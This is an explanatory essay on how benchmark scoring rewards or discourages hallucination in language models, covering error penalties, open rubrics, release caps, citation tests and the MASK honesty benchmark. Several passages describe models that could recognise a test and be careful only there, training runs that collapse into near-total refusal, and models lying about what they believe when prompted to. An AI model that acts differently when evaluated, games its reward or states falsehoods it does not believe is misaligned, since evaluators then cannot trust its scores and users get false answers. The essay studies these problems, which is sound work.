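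Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence on both sides. They used language models to judge overall quality, a common and cheap stand-in for human preference. When they trained Qwen3-8B to score well with such a judge, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. When they corrected a factual error in one sample reply, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. If users' preferences resemble these judges' scores, a company that trains its models to please users will get more falsehoods even if it ignores accuracy leaderboards.

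However, the judges liked the model almost as much after it was trained to avoid falsehoods. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, fell from 54.7% to 53.9%. Its biographies contained 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the missing claims were false. Another method, which rewarded the share of claims that a checker could verify, cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 42.2%. Users might well reject a vague model, but these results suggest that a model can become more truthful without becoming vague. Unlike the consistency check, the training also adds no computation to each answer, and the answers were shorter.

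This is the best reply to Xing, but it is incomplete because AlpacaEval mostly measures how a model handles requests it can act on, not how people react when a chatbot answers a direct question with "I don't know". A language model's rating of a reply also cannot show whether a customer comes back. To find out, a company would have to give some users a cautious model and others one that guesses, and compare how many stay.

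User demand also doesn't explain why hallucination rates differ so much among the models in Stanford HAI's chart, since the companies behind them sell to many of the same customers. Some of these companies have evidently found that they can sell a model that often answers "I don't know".

The two explanations are compatible, and they are hard to tell apart on Chatbot Arena because users' preferences determine its ranking. Penalising errors on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam would not change what those users prefer. It also would not settle how a chatbot should behave when nobody has told it how serious an error would be, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. The company has to choose that default, and it is free to decide how to weigh lost customers against false answers.

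## When a separate test can outweigh binary scores

Kalai and his co-authors do not say how much a hallucination test would have to count to make up for the points a cautious model loses elsewhere, but simple arithmetic gives an answer. The example below uses invented numbers because the OpenAI preprint gives none for its Models A and B.

### Two models and ten tests

Suppose Models A and B now face 100 questions, and both know 60 of the answers. On the other 40, A abstains and B guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. Under binary grading, A scores 60 and B scores about 70. If the test instead deducts a point for each error, A still scores 60, but B makes about 30 errors and scores about 40.

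Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests made up of questions like these. Nine use binary grading, and the tenth, a hallucination test, deducts a point per error. The cautious model scores 60 on all ten. The guesser scores 70 on the nine binary tests and 40 on the hallucination test, for an average of 67, so it wins even though the hallucination test works properly.

The leaderboard's operator could reverse this result without changing the nine binary tests. With a penalty of L points on the remaining test, the guesser's average is 70 − 3L, which falls below the cautious model's 60 once L exceeds 3.33. The operator could also keep the penalty at one point and give penalised tests more weight. The two models tie when those tests make up a third of the total weight, and the cautious model wins above that share.

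The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let w be the share of the total weight that carries an error penalty of L, and assume that the model follows one policy everywhere. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on the binary tests and p − L(1 − p) on the penalised ones. Its weighted average is

(1 − w)p + w[p − L(1 − p)] = p − wL(1 − p).

An abstention earns 0 everywhere. This is the ordinary penalty formula with wL in place of L, so guessing pays when

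p > wL/(1 + wL).

| Share of weight w | Error penalty L | wL | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A 10-point penalty for wrong answers on one test in ten discourages guessing exactly as much as a one-point penalty on all ten. Whether separate hallucination tests can offset binary ones therefore depends on how much weight they carry. Their current weight may well be too small, but a large enough weight could offset the binary scores.

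Kalai and colleagues prefer to give credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. The two versions rank models identically on a single test, but not in an average of several. Suppose the penalised tests carry weight w and give t for a blank, while the others give nothing. Abstaining then scores wt on average and answering scores p, the chance of being right, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above wt, which can never exceed w. With a tenth of the weight, a test that gives 90% credit for a blank sets the threshold at 0.09, whereas deducting the equivalent 9 points for an error sets it at 0.47. Rescaling every test to run from 0 to 100 before averaging weakens a penalty in the same way, removing most of its effect.

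Very large penalties make the ranking depend on the accuracy of one answer key. Ravikumar cites a finding that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. If a hallucination test had the same error rate, and each error caused the grader to reject a right answer, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 30 out of 100 at a penalty of 10.

### How much weight real models would need

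When the penalty is one point, wL equals w, so the break-even penalties given earlier for real models are also break-even weights. For o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, the break-even value was about 0.04, and 0.08 in the rerun for *Nature*. If every test on a leaderboard resembled SimpleQA, a one-point penalty on 4 to 8% of the weight, or between one test in 25 and one in 12, would put the cautious model ahead.

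Tests with a penalty would need much more weight to justify the consistency check in *Nature*. The check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and raised its score under a one-point penalty by 9, so tests with that penalty would have to carry 10/(10 + 9), or about 53%, of the weight before the check raised the model's combined score. The share is about 23% for GPT-5, 41% for Grok 4 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. With a three-point penalty, each share falls to a third of its value.

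The gap between 4% and 53% is largely due to how well each method separates good guesses from bad ones. The check made Gemini 3 Pro give up about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided. A model that estimated its chances more accurately would give up fewer, so a test with less weight would be enough to reward it. Almost any weight is enough to discourage blind guesses. A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so if one test in three hundred had a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing would lose points on average, provided birthdays came up equally often in all the tests. OpenAI's remark that one good hallucination test does little against "hundreds" of accuracy tests is therefore right about guesses with a fair chance of success, such as those on multiple-choice questions, but in theory wrong about OpenAI's own example of a wild guess.

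The invented example is also biased against separate tests because it assumes that all nine binary tests are full of questions the models are unsure about. Tests on which the cautious model and the guesser score the same don't affect the comparison. If only two of the nine contained such questions, the guesser would gain a total of 20 points on those two and lose 20 on the penalised test, so the models would tie.

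In the Qwen3-8B experiment by Chen and colleagues, abstaining on the two knowledge tests after extra training lowered the model's ten-test average by 0.7 points. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers on PopQA, abstaining would raise its score on that test from about −59 to −9. A separate test scored this way would need only about 1.4% of the total weight to offset the loss. This is one small model that knows few of the answers, so that figure is probably near the low end of the range across models.

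All these calculations assume that someone adds up the scores. A composite index has published weights, which its operator can change. A developer choosing between two candidate models, or a customer reading a launch announcement, has no formula. In those cases, w only loosely describes how much attention they give a hallucination score, and no one has measured that attention.

### Models that behave differently on different tests

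The formula also assumes that a model follows the same policy on every test, as OpenAI's preprint does when it describes language models as always in "test-taking" mode. But a model that could tell which test it was taking would abstain on the penalised one and guess on the other nine. In the invented example, it would score 60 on the penalised test and 70 on each of the others, for an average of 69, compared with 67 for the guesser and 60 for the cautious model.

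Such a model can do well on the hallucination test without losing points on other tests, so the main objection to separate tests no longer applies. Unfortunately, much of the reason for having them is also gone, because none of the ten tests measures whether the model abstains or guesses when an ordinary user asks it something. Its average of 69 and its place on the leaderboard would be the same either way.

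Large commercial models can follow different policies on when to answer, at least when the prompt asks them to. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of SimpleQA questions right when Kalai and colleagues simply asked them, and 46% when the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit. All four of their models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose. A model might also learn to recognise a test without being told, since a long run of short questions about obscure people is unlike ordinary conversation. This would not require any intention, because training on questions in that format could be enough to make the model abstain when it sees the format.

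A small model may struggle to learn several policies even when its developers want it to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that each had a different confidence threshold, stated in the prompt with the matching penalty for errors. The model learned to refuse, but it refused about as often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when errors carried no penalty. This behavior is close to the single policy that the formula assumes, although the experiments were preliminary and used one small model.

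So the effect of a separate test on ordinary behaviour depends on whether abstention learned on one kind of question carries over to others. Guessing seems to carry over easily. The mathematics training that made models call unavailable tools is one example. In another, *KARL* (2026) reports that versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 lost the ability to abstain on every dataset in the study after training with binary rewards on 19,200 factual questions from a single dataset, Natural Questions.

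The evidence on abstention is mixed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that learned to decline unanswerable questions and say what was missing from them. It improved at both in all eight subject areas tested, with little or no loss of accuracy on answerable questions, and the paper suggests that this behavior extended beyond the areas used in training. But the model hardly ever abstained on a set of questions taken from MMLU. *CalibraRL* (2026) trained models to answer from retrieved documents. Models trained on Natural Questions or HotpotQA remained useful on the two datasets they had not seen, but the results varied a good deal across pairings of training and test datasets.

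Abstention can be hard to teach, even on the kind of question used in training. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models on questions about who held a position or was married to whom at a given time. A typical unanswerable question is who the actress Anna Karina's husband was in 1966, a year after her divorce. Rewarding a model for saying "No Answer" in such cases made it better at spotting unanswerable questions than training on worked examples alone, but still carried a risk of overconfidence. According to the review of earlier work in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), teaching abstention by example also generalises poorly across subjects, and further training can erode what the model learned.

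Some of this variation may come from grouping different skills together. A model can notice that a question has no answer, or that a passage doesn't contain the answer, by reading carefully. Careful reading doesn't help it recognize that it has forgotten someone's birthday. A model could learn the first skill from a hallucination test without getting better at the second.

The ability to judge how likely an answer is to be right seems to carry over best. After the stated thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues had the model give a probability p with each answer, then used a simple cut-off to decide when it should abstain. In one version, a right answer scored 2p − p² and a wrong one lost p². If the model's real chance of being right is 60%, giving p as 1 scores 0.2 on average, while giving p as 0.6 scores 0.36, the highest possible. Trained this way on mathematics alone, the 4-billion-parameter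 model matched its stated confidence to its accuracy on SimpleQA about as well as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

This is encouraging for separate tests, because it means training on one subject can improve a model's estimates in a very different one. But it doesn't determine how the model uses those estimates. The developer still has to choose the cut-off for ordinary use, and can make it as lax as they like.

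### A release condition instead of a weight

A hallucination test can also work without being averaged with other scores. A developer could refuse to release a model whose error rate on the test exceeds a fixed maximum, however well it does on other tests. Chen and colleagues' rule for stopping training also set a limit, but on how far scores on ordinary benchmarks could fall.

Suppose the maximum is 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. The guesser in the example gets 30 wrong and fails, and it would still fail if there were ninety binary tests instead of nine. The cautious model passes, and it could guess on 13 of its 40 doubtful questions, gain about three points and stay just under the limit. A cap therefore acts like an error penalty that rises until the model complies, so no gain in accuracy can make up for exceeding it.

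The cap is also cruder than a penalty. It would fail a model that gets 88 questions right and 12 wrong, but pass one that gets 30 right and 9 wrong and leaves 61 blank. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the models would score 76 and 21, and most people would surely prefer the first model.

A cap on wrong answers, used alone, favours models that rarely answer. Ravikumar reproduces SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. With a cap of 20%, only Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku would have passed. Both left three quarters of the questions unanswered and got fewer than 6% right. If models also had to get at least 20% right, all eight would have failed.

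A model can quickly learn to exploit this loophole in training. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent, which looks things up before it answers, to refuse 99.9% of the time. Some of the training runs in *KARL* also ended in 100% abstention. Such a collapse is hard to undo with GRPO, because when every attempt is an abstention, they all score the same and the reward provides no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this failure mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and his co-authors recommend. A developer doesn't have to use a leaderboard's penalty as the training reward, but one under pressure to meet a strict cap would have to avoid this collapse.

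Wu and colleagues set out two conditions that a better test could follow. Of the questions a model answers, it should get at least a share t right. Of the questions it declines, the share it would have got right had it answered should be below t. The table applies both conditions to the invented example and counts a condition as met when there are no questions to apply it to.

| Policy | Right, among answers given | Would have been right, among abstentions | Passes at t = 0.5 | Passes at t = 0.75 |
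|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on the 40 doubtful questions | 100% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Answers everything | 70% | – | Yes | No |
| Answers nothing | – | 70% | No | Yes |

At any single threshold t, one of the two bad policies passes, because both are judged on the same figure, the 70% that the model gets right when it answers everything, and that figure is either below t or not. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because they want one model to meet both conditions at every threshold a user might state. A release rule for a fixed policy could use two different thresholds, for instance at least 75% right among the answers and less than 50% among the abstentions. Only the cautious model would pass. The tester would have to ask each declined question again with an instruction to guess, and trust that the model gave its best guess.

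A hard limit also gives developers a reason to retry. A model that errs on 11% of questions in the long run has about one chance in six of passing a 1,000-question test with a 10% error limit. If its developer submits five near-identical versions, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is more than half. Developers have entered many variants in Chatbot Arena, which suggests they would think of this. The tester would need to limit the number of attempts, keep the questions secret and check that the version tested is the version released. These measures don't help if the model can recognise the test, because a model that abstains on the test and guesses elsewhere can pass a release condition as easily as it can get the top average score.

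The developer is the obvious party to impose such a condition, because it controls the release and can test the finished product. But it can also waive its own rule when a rival launches something better. A leaderboard operator cannot stop a release, but it could refuse to rank any model that fails, which would matter to companies that want the publicity. Large customers are in some ways better placed than either. A hospital knows roughly how harmful a wrong dose is compared with a missing answer, so it can choose a limit that suits its purpose, write it into a contract and test models on its own questions. A regulator could bind every company at once, but it would first need a legal definition of an error and a reason for choosing a particular limit, which are easier to establish for a medical product than for a general chatbot.

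## Rescoring established benchmarks with the penalty stated

Kalai and colleagues prefer a small change to the established benchmarks over a heavier hallucination test or a release rule, either of which would leave those benchmarks as they are. They would keep the questions and the answer key, but add a sentence or two to each question explaining how errors and abstentions are scored.

### How the rescoring works

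To rescore a SimpleQA question, such as the one about Santa Anna's years as vice president, the tester picks a confidence threshold, say 0.75, and adds the matching scoring rule to the question. The model then answers or declines. A grader marks the reply correct, wrong or abstained, which earns 1, −3 or 0 points respectively. The tester then repeats the whole benchmark at other thresholds. If one of these is zero, that run gives the ordinary accuracy figure.

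OpenAI's 2025 preprint called the added rules "explicit confidence targets". Its sample wording tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. At a threshold of zero, the model should guess "as if you were taking an exam". The *Nature* paper uses the term *open rubric* for any question that makes clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions are scored. For a one-point penalty, it suggests the wording "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", followed by advice to abstain below 50% confidence. For plain accuracy, it suggests "only fully correct answers receive credit", followed by advice to guess when unsure.

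Instead of penalizing wrong answers, the rule can give credit for abstaining, which ranks models identically on a single test. At a threshold of 0.75, a model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 blanks scores 0.20 per question with the penalty and 0.80 with the credit. But a language model might react differently to the two wordings. Kalai and colleagues used the credit version in their experiment, and a small side test with the penalty version suggested similar performance.

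### Why the model should know the rule

Gemini 3 Pro's results illustrate the objection that no model is best under every hidden penalty. On plain SimpleQA questions, it got 71% right and 28% wrong. With the consistency check, which makes a model abstain when its two answers disagree, it got 61% right and 9% wrong. Under a hidden penalty of a quarter of a point per error, the version without the check scores higher, by 64 points to about 59, but under a full-point penalty the version with the check wins by 52 to 43. If the penalty is stated in the question, one model can behave like the version without the check when the penalty is small and like the version with it when the penalty is large.

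The preprint calls this ability *behavioral calibration*. A behaviorally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise abstains. (One sentence in the preprint mistakenly reverses this.) Testers can check for this by comparing the shares of right and wrong answers at different thresholds. They don't need to ask the model for a probability or decide how much confidence "I'm fairly sure" conveys.

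OpenAI's researchers argue that the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary or even random, since the same behaviour is ideal at every threshold. Nobody has to settle how much harm an error does, which is an advantage over a hidden penalty. Some disagreement remains, because imperfect models can still change rank between thresholds, and a leaderboard that reports a single number has to combine the results.

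The choice between penalties and credits then matters again. Converting a credit score into a penalty score divides it by 1 − t, which multiplies the gaps between models by 1, 2, 4 and 10 at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A plain average of the four penalty scores therefore depends mostly on the run at 0.9, while an average of credit scores leaves the gaps in each run unchanged. Operators could argue about these weights much as they argue about the size of a penalty, but the argument would be milder because no choice of weights lets a model raise its score by ignoring the stated rule.

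### The four-model experiment

The comparison with and without the consistency check was part of a larger test of this idea. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, twice in plain form and twice under each of four stated rules, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. GPT-4.1 graded the roughly 173,000 answers, and the whole experiment cost $2,778.56. A copy of the instructions for the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 but gives the same total cost, so the GPT-5 results may come from GPT-5.2.

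The researchers scored each model with and without the consistency check. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so they replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The table gives points per 100 questions, without the check and then with it.

| Model | Not stated, L = 0 | Not stated, L = 1 | Not stated, L = 3* | Not stated, L = 9* | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
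|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | −13 → 34 | −181 → −20 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | −83 → 0 | −347 → −84 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | −92 → −9 | −374 → −99 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | −53 → −26 | −233 → −146 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

\* These values are calculated from the first two columns of scores, so rounding could shift them by about 3 points at L = 3 and 9 points at L = 9.

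The check lowered every score when plain questions were scored for accuracy, but raised them all under the stated rules, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while standard accuracy scoring discourages it.

The gain of one or two points at a stated penalty of zero comes from choosing the better of two guesses, not from abstaining. An unstated penalty of about half a point was enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models, so the incentive can reverse even when the question doesn't mention the penalty.

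However, stating the rule in the question helped even without the consistency check. It raised the models' scores at a penalty of 1 by 3 to 20 points, because they abstained more. Grok 4 scored about as well with the added text (22 points) as with the check (21), which takes more computation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14 with either. The other two models did better with the check, and all four did best with both.

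Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they still answered too often at the higher penalties. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

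The researchers call this overconfidence. It could also mean that a model estimates its chances well but fails to apply the rule. Moon drew the same distinction between having an estimate and acting on it. Mistakes in the answer key probably explain only a little of it. Even at a penalty of 9, a model whose answers were all correct would score below zero only if the grader marked more than one in ten of them wrong.

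Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylized. They used default settings, did not adjust for the models' different running costs, and chose the consistency check because it is simple, although better methods exist. The results are therefore better evidence of how each model responds to a stated rule than of which of the four is most reliable.

### Models that are careful only on request

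Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated confidence threshold are closer to ordinary use, since users rarely state one. A model that followed penalties when they were stated and guessed when none was stated would do very well on an open-rubric benchmark, but ordinary users would get as many false answers as before.

When the questions did not mention the one-point penalty for errors, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7, GPT-5 scored 5 and Grok 4 scored 2. When the questions stated the penalty, the order reversed, with Grok 4 on 22, GPT-5 on 18 and Claude on 14. The gaps in the first ordering are small enough that neighbours might swap places in a rerun, but Grok's move from 5 points behind Claude to 8 points ahead is substantial. Without the stated penalty, Grok 4 answered about 96% of the questions and got nearly half of them wrong, but it also improved most when the penalty was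 stated. On these results, a customer might reasonably prefer Grok 4 if they write careful instructions, or Claude if they just type questions.

Open rubrics therefore stop benchmarks from penalizing a cautious default, though they don't reward one. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on plain accuracy, but by only 4 when the question included an instruction to guess. The same instruction put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, but raised GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so abstaining on those questions had been sensible.

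The easiest part of the proposal to adopt is a single instruction to guess, with no penalty for wrong answers. A cautious model would then recover most of the accuracy it now loses on a leaderboard, which is the central complaint against binary grading, and nobody would have to agree on the size of the penalty, L. Developers could still release a model that guesses, but they would no longer need to do so to protect their scores.

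The default is also easier to change if a model follows stated thresholds. OpenAI's preprint suggests putting the rule in the system message, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. A company could set a threshold there for all its users. But the negative scores in *Nature* show that asking for 75% confidence would not guarantee that 75% of the answers were right, so the company would have to measure the accuracy and raise the stated threshold if necessary. Not every model can adjust to a stated threshold, either. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained refused about equally often at every one.

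### A hidden penalty for retrieval products

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) did the opposite and didn't tell the systems how their answers would be scored. They tested products built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a customer's documents and passes what it finds to a language model. Companies usually buy these products to get answers from their own files, or to find out that the files don't contain one.

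In August 2026, the researchers put 1,000 questions from a re-checked version of SimpleQA to three commercial products and to GPT-5.4 without retrieval, three times each. All three products searched the same 1,000 documents. A wrong answer lost four points, so answering raised the expected score only above 80% confidence. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 questions. The researchers kept these questions and counted any answer from a product as wrong, even a true one, because it must have come from the model's memory rather than the documents.

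| System | Right | Abstained | Points per 100, L = 4 | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 86.2 | 22.2% |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 79.3 | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 76.7 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | −193.3 | – |

When the three products answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time. They differed far more in how often they declined to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product usually declined when its search returned no sources, while Gemini's almost always answered. Gemini's product had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's scored highest at all four penalties the researchers tried (1, 2, 4 and 9). At a penalty of 9, Gemini's came last.

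Much of this reordering comes from the special treatment of the 18 questions. Gemini's product answered them 53 times out of 54, and 33 of those answers were true. If true answers to these questions counted as right, Gemini's product would lead at a penalty of 1, with about 94 points to 93 for OpenAI's. It would stay second at a penalty of 9, with about 70 points to 66 for CustomGPT.ai's. Fewer than 2% of the questions therefore decide part of the ranking. A buyer who wants answers only from the documents would accept that, but such a buyer is asking for more than the avoidance of false statements.

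All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They used judges from three model families, released their records, and did not rank their own product first. After the tests, they also found a flaw in their set-up. They had instructed the OpenAI and Gemini products to rely on the documents and given them wording for declining, but CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept such an instruction with each question. CustomGPT.ai's product, which declined most often, was therefore the only one tested without the instruction. The default behaviour measured for the other two is partly a response to the researchers' prompt.

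Even so, this design comes closer than an open rubric to measuring what customers get when they don't ask for caution. It also works on existing answers, as long as the records separate abstentions from errors. As Do Rosario and colleagues point out, leaderboards could adopt it without changing how they question models. An open rubric requires new runs, and measures whether a model can change its behaviour when the penalty for an error changes.

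Publishing results at several penalties partly answers the objection that a hidden penalty is arbitrary. If one product leads at all of them, as OpenAI's did, its rivals cannot blame the tester's choice of penalty. If the ranking of two products changes with the penalty, customers have to decide which penalty suits their own use. A benchmark could also ask every question both with and without the rule, as Kalai and colleagues did, and publish both sets of scores, which would make it easy to spot a model that is careful only when given the rule.

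### Benchmarks with no place for a blank

SimpleQA was easy to convert because it has separate grades for correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Wei and colleagues (2024), who describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted models to skip questions they weren't confident about. Most of the headline benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors surveyed have no grade for an unattempted answer, so someone would have to decide what counts as one.

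Testers can add "I don't know" to the options in multiple-choice benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro. In mathematics benchmarks, the grader can check for a refusal before comparing the answer with the reference. IFEval is harder to adapt. One of its tasks asks for a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and a model can check both conditions before replying. "I don't know" would meet the comma condition but not the length condition. Kalai and colleagues consider it conceivable, though unlikely, that IFEval's graders would find such a reply adequate.

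Penalizing wrong answers is harder when the answers are long. OpenAI's preprint counts a biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood, but says it would be natural to consider how many it contains. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is only about 67%, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model should refuse to write it. Most readers would rather have the biography, so a penalty for each false claim would suit them better, but the grader would then have to separate and check every claim.

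The preprint names SWE-bench as a benchmark that should adopt confidence targets, but does not explain how a model would abstain from a software problem. The obvious way is to submit no code change and report that it could not find a reliable fix. Suppose a model submits changes for 100 problems, and 70 work and 30 fail. With a penalty of 3 points per failure, it scores 70 − 90 = −20. If it withheld 20 of the bad changes but also 5 good ones, it would score 65 − 30 = 35. Under binary grading, the same caution would lower its score from 70 to 65.

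This would reward a model for testing its work before submitting it, which programmers presumably want. However, a programmer may find a nearly finished change with an honest warning more useful than no change at all. A failed change is also not a hallucination in itself, though the accompanying message may falsely claim that the problem is fixed. A grader that only runs the tests would deduct the same three points whether the model warned that its change might not work or said that everything passed. To reward honesty, SWE-bench would have to let a model mark a change as unverified, or have a grader read the message as well as run the code.

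A penalty also makes faulty tests distort scores more. If the tests reject a change that works, the model loses one point under binary grading and four with a penalty of 3. The maintainers of a coding benchmark would therefore need to check their tests more carefully before adopting a large penalty.

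## What separate hallucination tests do that rescored benchmarks cannot

Rescoring a benchmark doesn't change its questions. Most headline benchmarks test one answer at a time, without sources, so no change in scoring can show whether a chatbot invents court cases or builds on a mistake it made earlier in a conversation. A new test can include questions that bring out these failures.

### Citations and long conversations

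*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the previous answer, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each domain except coding, and checked up to five claims per reply. For each claim, a language model acting as judge searches the web, opens pages and PDF files, and decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In the researchers' example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is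 real, but it says the answers should not change over time. Coding replies rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole reply and marks it as a hallucination if it contains a made-up package, import or function call.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models with the lowest averages.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with web search |
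|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These figures count a true statement with the wrong source as a failure, and a model without search has to cite from memory, so Claude Opus 4.5 may be wrong less than 60% of the time without search. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed, but only 88% about whether the source supported the claim.

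Web search mostly fixed the first kind of failure. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds separately.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

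With search on, about three quarters of Claude's hallucinations on these questions cited a real source, as did nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's. A user who clicks the link and finds a genuine paper will probably stop checking. Forum AI, a start-up that tests chatbots on news, found something similar when it put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors, though Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model.

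Outside coding, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came up again later. At least 80% did not, so the rates may have risen because the follow-up questions were harder. In coding, where follow-ups tended to narrow the task, the rate fell.

A model that stops citing papers for things they don't say loses nothing on GPQA or SWE-bench. Bad citations therefore resemble the "Certainly" habit, which Kalai and his co-authors think a single test can fix. People who want mainstream scores changed can accept the earlier findings and still object that a test nobody ranks by helps buyers without changing what developers optimise. But that objection depends on a conflict between scores, so it is weak for citations. GPT-5.2 without thinking averaged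 58.8% on HalluHard, where lower is better, against 71.8% for GPT-5. Both models came out before the benchmark, while binary grading was still the norm, so neither HalluHard nor rescoring can explain the improvement.

The objection is stronger for obscure facts. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, models often abstained when asked about paintings and papers that did not exist, but tended to invent details about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen traces of the real items, so a guess has some chance of being right. Ordinary benchmarks give models an incentive to make such guesses, which a hallucination test is meant to discourage, and rescoring would reduce that incentive.

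### Lying about something the model knows

A confidence threshold doesn't help when a model knows the right answer but gives a different one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, intending someone to accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood.

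One of their examples concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that believes the rate was 9% and says so is inaccurate but honest. If it believes the rate was 11.4% but writes 4% in a press statement because the client would like a low number, its belief is accurate but it is lying. A model that gives a different figure each time has no belief about the rate, so its answer may be a hallucination but does not count as a lie. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would fall into this last group.

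The benchmark has 1,500 examples. In each, the researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie. They also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, in separate conversations, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another language model extracts the answers, and a program compares them. The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86% of them.

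Of the ten models listed, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (27%) and Grok 2 most often (63%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A high score on a knowledge benchmark, however strictly it penalises errors, is therefore a poor guide to whether a model under pressure will say what it believes.

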